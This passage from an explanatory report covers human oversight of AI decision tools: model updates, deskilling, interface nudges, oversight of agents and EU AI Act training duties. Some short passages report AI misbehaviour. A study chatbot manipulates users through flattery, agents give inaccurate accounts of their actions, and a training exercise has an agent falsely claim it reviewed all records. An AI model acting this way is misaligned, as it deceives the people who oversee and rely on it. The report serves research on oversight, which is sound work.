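A compatibility score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. The researchers calculated scores for models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. For each prediction task, they trained one version on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Even the most compatible replacement was wrong on about a quarter of the cases that the old version got right.

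Updates to mature products should usually be more compatible than updates to a weak model trained on 200 examples. In the hospital example, an improvement from 95% to 98% accuracy gives a compatibility score of at least about 0.98. A high score can still hide a serious problem if the new errors fall on one group of patients. A buyer should therefore ask the developer for the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These cases also make good refresher material. Developers can reduce the need to retrain users by penalising new errors when they train the model. Bansal and colleagues found that this could raise compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

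Users may not notice an update unless someone tells them. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to use facial recognition to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. Across eight searches, the software switched at random between an old model and a new one. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20, but participants were right about whether the model had changed only 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They thought it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and in 62% of the cases where it had not.

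These participants were new to the software and usually saw a different photograph in each search, so experienced users might do better. But research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Deployers should therefore at least tell users about an update, and the notice has to say what changed. If an update makes a system less reliable for elderly patients, a doctor who learns only that there is a new version has no reason to take more care with them.

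### What should trigger retraining

A new version is one of several events that can make earlier training wrong or reveal a gap in it.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to teach or practise |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Where the software makes mistakes | New errors, and old warnings that no longer apply |
| New population | How often an alert or score is right | Error rates and typical cases in the new group |
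| Observed drift (a gradual change in accuracy or in the cases) | How well scores match outcomes | What has changed, and what to do until someone fixes it |
| Incident | Possibly nothing, if the weakness was always there | The case that went wrong, and similar cases where the advice is right |

How often an alert is right can change with the population, even if the software stays the same. As the earlier hospital example showed, most of a tool's alerts can be right where a condition is common, and most can be wrong where it is rare. A nurse who moves between two such wards needs to know this before the first shift.

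After an incident, it would be better to give the case to several colleagues, without telling them what happened, before sending everyone on the same course again. If nearly all of them catch the error, the person involved may need help or may have been too busy. If most of them miss it, the whole team needs practice, or the software has a problem that training can't fix.

A short notice may be enough for updates that change only the appearance of the screen or leave nearly all the advice the same. The decision to retrain users should depend on which answers have changed, since overall accuracy can rise only slightly even when the answers for particular groups change a lot.

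### When unaided skill fades

Users may also become worse at doing the work alone if they stop practising because the software does much of it. Researchers call this deskilling.

If people's own judgment declined, they would make worse decisions even if they trusted the software no more than before. In the invented child-protection office, workers made 796 right decisions in 1,000. If they still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, but their own accuracy when they rejected advice fell by 15 percentage points, they would make only 775. A test that measured only how often they followed right and wrong advice would not detect this loss.

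The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect growths. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

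In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a decline of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the decline.

But the patients and the workload differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for differences such as age and sex, but the later patients may still have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting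 the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The results with AI add to the doubt. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Their skill may have faded too much for the AI to make up for it, but the rate would also have dropped if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy was practically unchanged.

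A newer study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

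| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's adjusted results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. A modest loss is still possible, especially since some inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

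Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If that is right, using AI may temporarily reduce attention without destroying the skill. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring. In a 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

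*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with news in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with images were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

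The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. But on new items people judged just after using it, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this fall came from fake items. On the items people judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (the confidence interval runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise).

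The larger fall right after using the chatbot suggests that people were tired or had stopped making an effort, and that they partly recovered between sessions. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the study could also explain some of the decline. The researchers had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so the results don't show how people would cope with its mistakes.

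The four-week experiment gives good reason to doubt that getting right answers from AI teaches people to find them on their own. In an earlier study of 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with a chatbot but was back at 60% on new items without it. People may not notice that they aren't learning. In the four-week experiment, 18 of the 67 participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them, though the group as a whole got no better at the task without it.

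### What to practise without AI

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, and their pilots regularly return to a simulator for training and checks. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

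The comparison is limited because a pilot may have to take over within seconds, while a caseworker can usually ask a colleague. But it suggests that in a refresher without AI, people should practise the judgements the software normally makes or prompts, instead of routine steps they still do every day.

A radiologist could search old scans for tumours without seeing the software's marks, including some scans with tumours that the software missed. A caseworker could read a referral without a score, pick out the signs of danger, say what information is missing and decide how urgent the case is. A recruiter could write down what the job requires and rank a few CVs before seeing the software's order. Each then needs feedback, from a confirmed diagnosis where there is one or from experienced colleagues where there is no clear answer.

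People practising without AI advice have to notice the problem and produce an answer themselves, whereas a module with seeded errors gives them advice to question. An employer can combine the two in one session by giving some cases with AI advice and some without. This also helps show whether a poor result comes from trusting the software too much or from not knowing the work well enough.

### A yearly course or measured performance?

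A yearly course is easy to plan and record, and it reaches people who do not realise they have forgotten something. But if an update arrives a month after the course, users may work with outdated advice for eleven months. The course also takes as much time from people who do not need it as from those who do.

Retraining people when their performance falls avoids some unnecessary training. Zhou describes a programme at Stanford that monitors each doctor's colonoscopy detection rates and inspection times, and helps those with lower detection rates improve. This approach works best where results arrive quickly and the same measure applies to many cases.

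But individual results are often too uncertain for a strict rule. If a doctor's true detection rate falls from 28% to 22%, as in the Polish study, and we measure it with 100 colonoscopies before and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, as large as the fall. Small tests are also imprecise. If an office retrains everyone who catches fewer than six of ten seeded errors, it will retrain about 15% of workers who normally catch 70%, and pass about 38% of those who normally catch only half.

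It makes sense to combine regular practice with reviews prompted by specific events. An office could give everyone a few short cases every two or three months, some with AI and some without, and add up each person's results over several rounds before deciding who needs more training. A new version of the system or a serious incident should prompt an immediate review. If a regulator or employer also requires a yearly course, the office can use it to go over the cases people got wrong during the year.

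## What does a human in the loop need besides training?

A caseworker who did well on last month's practice cases can still accept a wrong recommendation when they have only two minutes for each family. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, complain that guidelines tell users to audit and double-check what AI produces but rarely give them the means to do so. A stronger claim is that over-reliance comes mainly from working conditions and the interface. If that is right, employers should fix those before paying for courses.

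A trained reviewer needs at least five things:

| Condition | In the invented child-protection office | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each case | Workers can open the file when something looks odd | Checking one family delays the next |
| Independent evidence | Workers have the record of the call, earlier files and a colleague who has not seen the score | They can only reread the software's reasons |
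| Authority to override | The worker's decision takes effect | Workers notice errors but cannot stop them |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Rejecting advice takes no more paperwork than accepting it | Accepting becomes the safe choice |
| A workload that allows checking | The office limits daily cases and schedules breaks | Attention fades during the shift |

The case for authority and freedom from penalties rests more on common sense than on experiments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and barring people from reviewing work if they benefit from its approval. They also suggest tracking changes in review times and override rates, which could reveal tired reviewers. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A worker who expects that may start overriding the system to look attentive,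 or stop doing so to look fast.

A reviewer needs a way to look beyond the sources the software has picked, because those sources are not independent of its advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if no cited source seemed to support it and 77% of the time if one did. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the model's answer and 35% of the time if one did. Those rates imply that d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.0 without a supporting source and about 0.35 with one. The physicians judged which sources were supportive, so some may have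 called a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

### Two minutes per case

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for 200 cases and needs 90 seconds per case to read it, read the advice and record a decision. That takes five hours, which leaves two for checking the advice. At six minutes per check, the reviewer can check 20 cases. If the advice is wrong in 5% of cases, ten are wrong, and a reviewer who chooses which cases to check at random will check one of those ten on average.

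Training could help the reviewer choose which cases to check. Someone who knows the software's weak spots might pick 20 cases that include five of the ten errors. But training doesn't give the reviewer time to check more than 20, so a manager who assigns 200 cases to one reviewer has in effect decided to leave 180 unchecked. At seven and a half minutes per case, one person could check 56 a day, so the office would need almost four people to check all 200.

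It is less clear whether hurrying also makes people more likely to accept wrong advice in the cases they do examine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and may depend on the task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review as finding that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to keep in mind.

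### Is the interface the main cause?

In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, over-reliance disappeared once the screen made wrong routes obvious, which supports the idea that the interface matters most. The evidence for teaching people to guard against their own biases is weaker. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which such training reduced errors by mental health professionals and a study in which it did not help medical students.

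*AI Watchdog* (2026) compares briefing people beforehand with warning them during a conversation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example through flattery. Without protection, people followed its steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. A briefing beforehand did not reduce it significantly, though briefed people were the best at flagging manipulative messages.

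This is only moderate evidence against training. Each group had just 30 people, and the benefit of the briefing narrowly missed statistical significance. A short briefing is far weaker training than practice with feedback. Because the scored decisions followed manipulative messages, the experiment cannot show whether the warnings would also make people distrust good advice.

Other results show large differences between people who used the same interface. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones, and students in the Berlin simulator who had seen one early failure were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. So the claim that over-reliance comes mainly from the interface is too strong. The interface and the workload largely determine whether a person looks at the evidence, but someone who doesn't know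 what a normal lactate value is can't interpret a lactate result.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people must stop and think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants decided first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

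| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because people lost about as much by rejecting right advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice (based on the last row, which is calculated from the averages above it). The three designs did not differ significantly, so waiting worked about as well as deciding first.

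Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be chance. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort cope with wrong advice. It had no significant effect on people who enjoy such effort less, so a hospital could find that it does little for the staff who most need help.

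Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but note that studies often ignore users' expertise and the difficulty of the task. According to *AI Watchdog*, a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues found that cognitive forcing did not protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. In *AI Watchdog*'s own experiment, the warnings no longer had a detectable benefit when people had to write a reply to each one.

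Deciding before consulting an AI doesn't guarantee independence from it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before consulting an AI agent ended up agreeing with it more than physicians who used it throughout, and were no more accurate. Much of that agreement was on correct diagnoses, so it is not evidence of over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither result is strong evidence that one order is best in every setting.

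Another option is to present advice more tentatively. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested this by giving clinicians a list of "options to consider", and poor advice still influenced their decisions. They chose a listed plan more often than clinicians without AI, both when the advice was good (57.2% compared with 29.7%) and when it was poor (17.8% compared with 1.8%). The two increases did not differ significantly. A list of options to avoid had little effect overall, but when it wrongly included a good plan, the share of clinicians who chose that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

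### Disclaimers and other changes to the advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice with 400 people. One was a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted words the model had been less sure of when generating them. The last left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. Everyone answered each question alone first. These are the results for two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, counting only cases where the person and the model disagreed:

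| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | – |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | About the same |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | Longer |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | Longest |

The disclaimer did best and took almost no time, but the result is fragile. It barely reached significance (p = 0.04) and did not recur when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Kıyak and colleagues found no effect from a similar warning, and neither did Skitka when the word "Verify" appeared beside each directive. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a message that never changes. A disclaimer is easy to add, but an employer shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

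In the bean task, leaving out the answer made people more reluctant to use the model's advice but no better at judging it. If any movement towards the model's estimate counts as following it, people followed helpful advice 67% of the time without the answer and 91% with it. For unhelpful advice, the figures were 57% and 85%. Their ability to tell helpful from unhelpful advice (d′) was about 0.3 in both conditions. Without the answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer.

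Participants rated all three versions as less helpful than unchanged advice. Those who saw highlighting also thought the advice was less accurate and felt less confident. Their confidence was a poor guide to how well they were doing. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

### A traffic light for trained physicians

The Lahore researchers, who had found that AI-trained physicians scored 14 points lower with flawed advice, then tested a safeguard. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the results for 72 AI-trained physicians. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

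Half of the physicians also saw a nudge, a cue that steers behaviour without restricting choice. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

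Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on those. This is better evidence than most because the participants were physicians working on medical cases and the nudge showed them where to look. A reviewer who has 200 cases and time to check only 20 needs that kind of help.

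The result may not carry over fully to a clinic. People had planted the errors, and other models may spot such errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models are confident in the same wrong diagnosis, a green light could make a physician less careful. The overall score also cannot show whether the nudge made physicians reject correct advice more often, or which parts of the nudge helped.

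### Do training and interface changes add up?

The nudge helped physicians who already had at least ten hours of training, so training had not made it redundant. But the trial included no untrained physicians, so it could not test whether training made the nudge more effective. That would take four groups: one with neither training nor the interface change, one with only training, one with only the interface change, and one with both.

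The traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues tested lessons and an interface change, on-screen recommendations, both separately and together. Lessons alone raised accuracy by 5.4 points and recommendations alone by 4.2. People who had both gained only 2.7 points, compared with the 9.6 they would have gained if the two effects had added up.

These figures are uncertain because the groups had about 50 people each, but they are a good reason not to assume that two helpful measures will help twice as much as one. Trained people used the AI's answer much more often when they also saw recommendations, so they may have followed the recommendations instead of applying what they had learned. An employer that adds a warning light should test trained staff with and without it.

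### When the software acts by itself

AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In the invented office, an agent might collect a family's records, write a summary, draft an assessment and book a visit. A risk score has no effect until a worker uses it, but an agent may have already sent a letter to the wrong address before a worker looks at its summary.

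Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes human oversight worse over time. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be wrong. It also asks for permission repeatedly, and after enough harmless requests, people approve without reading. Because they now watch instead of doing the work, they lose track of the situation and may lose the skill to step in, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Developers may then treat these careless approvals as a sign of success and train the agent to produce plans that are even easier to approve.

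The argument about speed and volume is convincing, and it holds even for an overseer whose skills never decline. The claim about lasting decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues argue for it in a position paper rather than testing it in an experiment, and their evidence includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Studies of doctors who use AI have found mixed results on whether unaided skill declines. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility.

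One reply is that nobody has to watch every step. A manager doesn't read every email an employee sends, and people could supervise agents in a similar way, through sampling, checkpoints and escalation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend much of this themselves, including limits on what an agent may do without approval, reviews of work in batches, automatic checks and later audits. The remaining disagreement is over whether such supervision works when people are tired and their tools are poorly designed.

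Sampling means examining a random share of finished work thoroughly. If an agent handles 200 cases and gets ten wrong, a reviewer who examines 20 has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one error. That is a reasonable way to learn that the agent has a problem, but on average the reviewer misses nine of the ten errors. Sampling suits work that someone can still correct.

Checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person approves, suit actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending a letter. They work only if they are rare enough for people to take each one seriously, and even then people may miss errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people had to identify the plan's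 hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. None of these groups missed significantly fewer errors than people who got no extra questions, though the group that did both rated the questions most helpful.

In escalation, the agent or a separate program passes unusual cases to a person. This saves the most time, but an agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't escalate it, so a person still needs to check a random sample of the cases that looked routine.

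Training for this role would have to cover more than judging a single recommendation. Overseers need to know which systems the agent can change, which of its actions are irreversible, and how to stop it. They also need to sample cases at random rather than pick easy ones, and when they find an error, trace which other cases it affected. Mitchell and colleagues would also teach overseers to notice when their attention flags, and would have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

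Practice exercises could include seeded errors here too. In one exercise, an agent has to summarise four records about a family, but the trainer has deleted one. The agent reports that it reviewed all four, but its action log shows three files opened and one error message. A trainee who reads only the report will approve it, while one who compares it with the log will find the gap and should then check whether the agent has done the same with other families.

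## What do laws and regulators require of user training?

Training, time to check a system's output and the authority to override it cost employers money, so what users get depends largely on what the law requires. The most detailed rules are in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI systems. Its general training duty covers nearly everyone who uses AI at work, but the duty is light and became lighter in July 2026. Stricter duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, but they start in December 2027 at the earliest.

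### Article 4 before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the Act covers providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority for anything other than private purposes. A hospital, a recruitment agency and a self-employed translator with a chatbot are all deployers. From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, "to their best extent", that employees, contractors and others who operated AI for them had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Nobody defined "sufficient level", as Clemens notes in *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026), a guide for freelancers, and a training industry developed in the absence of a definition.

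The European Union changed the wording of its AI literacy requirement on 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force. Providers and deployers now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must take into account what their staff already know, where the staff will use the system, and on whom. Under a newly added sentence, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

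The hypothetical child-protection office would therefore have to consider how much its caseworkers know and how a wrong score could affect a family. If it gave caseworkers and accountants the same course, it would have trouble showing that it had considered either.

The amendment probably made a smaller change than the one described in a source Clemens cites, from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to make an effort. The words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty, and the European Commission told employers in 2025, in its questions and answers *AI Literacy*, that they did not have to measure their employees' knowledge. The amendment mainly removed the risk that a court or regulator would read the old wording more strictly.

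The legal definition of AI literacy stayed the same. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter, defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition does not explicitly include the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

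### How the employers' duty survived

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed removing the duty altogether and having the Commission and national governments promote AI literacy instead. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission estimated this would save businesses €222.75 million, more than half of the €429.5 million a year it hoped to save through all its amendments to the Act. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

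Telecommunications companies supported the change to the AI literacy duty. The European consumer organisation BEUC and the EU's data protection authorities opposed it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted employers to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

In the preamble to the new regulation, the European Union explains that it softened the duty because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. It adds that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The argument about small companies is reasonable, since even a company that trains its staff well has to spend time proving it. The last argument is weaker, because a duty is meant for employers who do not already treat literacy as a priority, and those who do lose little by having one. A government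 campaign is also unlikely to teach a nurse where a particular hospital's sepsis alert goes wrong.

In March 2026 the national governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, largely kept the Commission's proposal. Five days later, two committees of the Parliament voted by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for a version that would still require providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026). It is close to the committees' version and leaves employers with a weaker duty than before.

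### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. It requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it or decide not to use it, and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

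Article 14's awareness requirement is a low standard. The students in Skitka's flight simulator were aware and still followed most of the wrong directives. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a paragraph in the manual, which would probably change little. The requirements about interpreting and overriding output are more demanding, because the system has to give the overseer something to interpret and a way to act on it. But a provider can't control how many cases a manager gives each reviewer.

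The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is stricter than Article 4, which only requires employers to take suitable measures, because the overseer must be competent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the softer wording of Article 4 leaves these requirements in place.

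Article 26 does not define "necessary support", which could plausibly include enough time to check a case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record both the advice and the final decision, an employer can use them to see how often people override the system, but not whether those overrides were correct.

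The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

### When the stricter duties start

Most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates:

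| High-risk systems | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Certain systems for recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU product laws in Annex I | Some medical devices that contain AI | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III lists particular uses, so a system is not high-risk merely because a recruiter or an official works with it. The child-protection office would have to check whether its use of the software is listed.

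These duties will not apply to many older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules take effect, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to further copies of the same model. A recruiter could therefore buy software in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26, as long as the same model first went on sale in 2026 and its design has not changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

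The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products where existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when this applies. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still need competent overseers for a high-risk device.

### What regulators accept as evidence

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that employers do not need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer to comply with Article 4. It recommends that they work out who uses which system, for what purpose and with what risks, then choose training to match, perhaps in stages from basic to role-specific. It also recommends that they record the type, content and length of the training and who took part, evaluate regularly whether it met its objectives, and offer refreshers when needed, for example because the system or its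 use has changed. Regular evaluation with refreshers as needed fits the evidence on forgetting and software updates better than a fixed yearly course would.

Under the 27 July 2026 version of the Commission's answers, quoted by Clemens, organisations do not need a certificate and can keep an internal record of training and other guidance. The 2025 version, *AI Literacy*, listed some minimum steps. An organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI, consider whether it develops AI or only uses it and what risks its systems pose, and build its training on that analysis.

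The Commission also warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might often not be enough. It said that even employees who only use ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn about hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false statements as fact. It also said that a human in the loop needs skills specific to the system in use. This last point is the most relevant to decision support, because a general course about AI would not meet that need.

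The right amount of evidence depends on the work. Clemens thinks freelancers can comply with a one-page note on how they use AI and a dated list of what they have learned, about half a page a year. That seems reasonable for someone who writes advertisements, but it would be far too little for an office whose staff use a risk score to help decide whether to visit a child.

### Who enforces Article 4, and with what penalties

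National market surveillance authorities have had the power to enforce Article 4 for most organisations since August 2026. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026) also names the AI Office of Ireland. Some countries were slower to prepare. The Netherlands opened a public consultation on its enforcers and sanctions only in April 2026, according to a timeline by SAIG.

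The Commission's AI Office has a narrower role. With some exceptions, it supervises AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems in very large online platforms and search engines. It is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A hospital that buys a chatbot from a large AI company therefore answers to its national authority.

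For most employers, the Act itself sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 4. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended rules, lists the provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 4.

Each country must set its own penalties for breaching Article 4. These can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the same failure could bring a heavier penalty in one country than in another. However, the AI Office can apply the €15 million or 3% maximum to the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. An AI company whose staff use its own chatbot could in principle face that maximum for neglecting their training, while a hospital would face whatever its national law provides.

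Large fines for poor training alone seem unlikely. The Commission said in 2025 that penalties must be proportionate and would be more likely if a lack of training were proven to have led to an incident. Scilife, a software vendor, expects that gaps in training will mostly count against companies that a regulator is already investigating for something else. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but they can sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

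### The United States, California and the United Kingdom

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets training requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. It does not bind private employers. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate such AI have enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. They had a year to document this and other minimum practices. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it grants itself a waiver. The threat of losing the system may motivate a manager more than an uncertain fine would.

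California instead defines what a competent reviewer has to do. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Their duties include notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out. These duties do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. To qualify, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

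A California business can avoid some obligations by having a competent reviewer. This gives it a reason to train people properly, but also to claim that a hurried employee who clicks "approve" knows how to interpret the output. The effect on training will depend largely on how closely the agency examines such claims.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, and applies extra safeguards to significant decisions of that kind. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in earlier AI guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it instead of applying it routinely. Its advice on training, which is unusually close to the research, is that reviewers should learn the system's limits, when and why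 it may mislead them, and how their own expertise is supposed to complement it.

### Does a duty to train produce competence or records?

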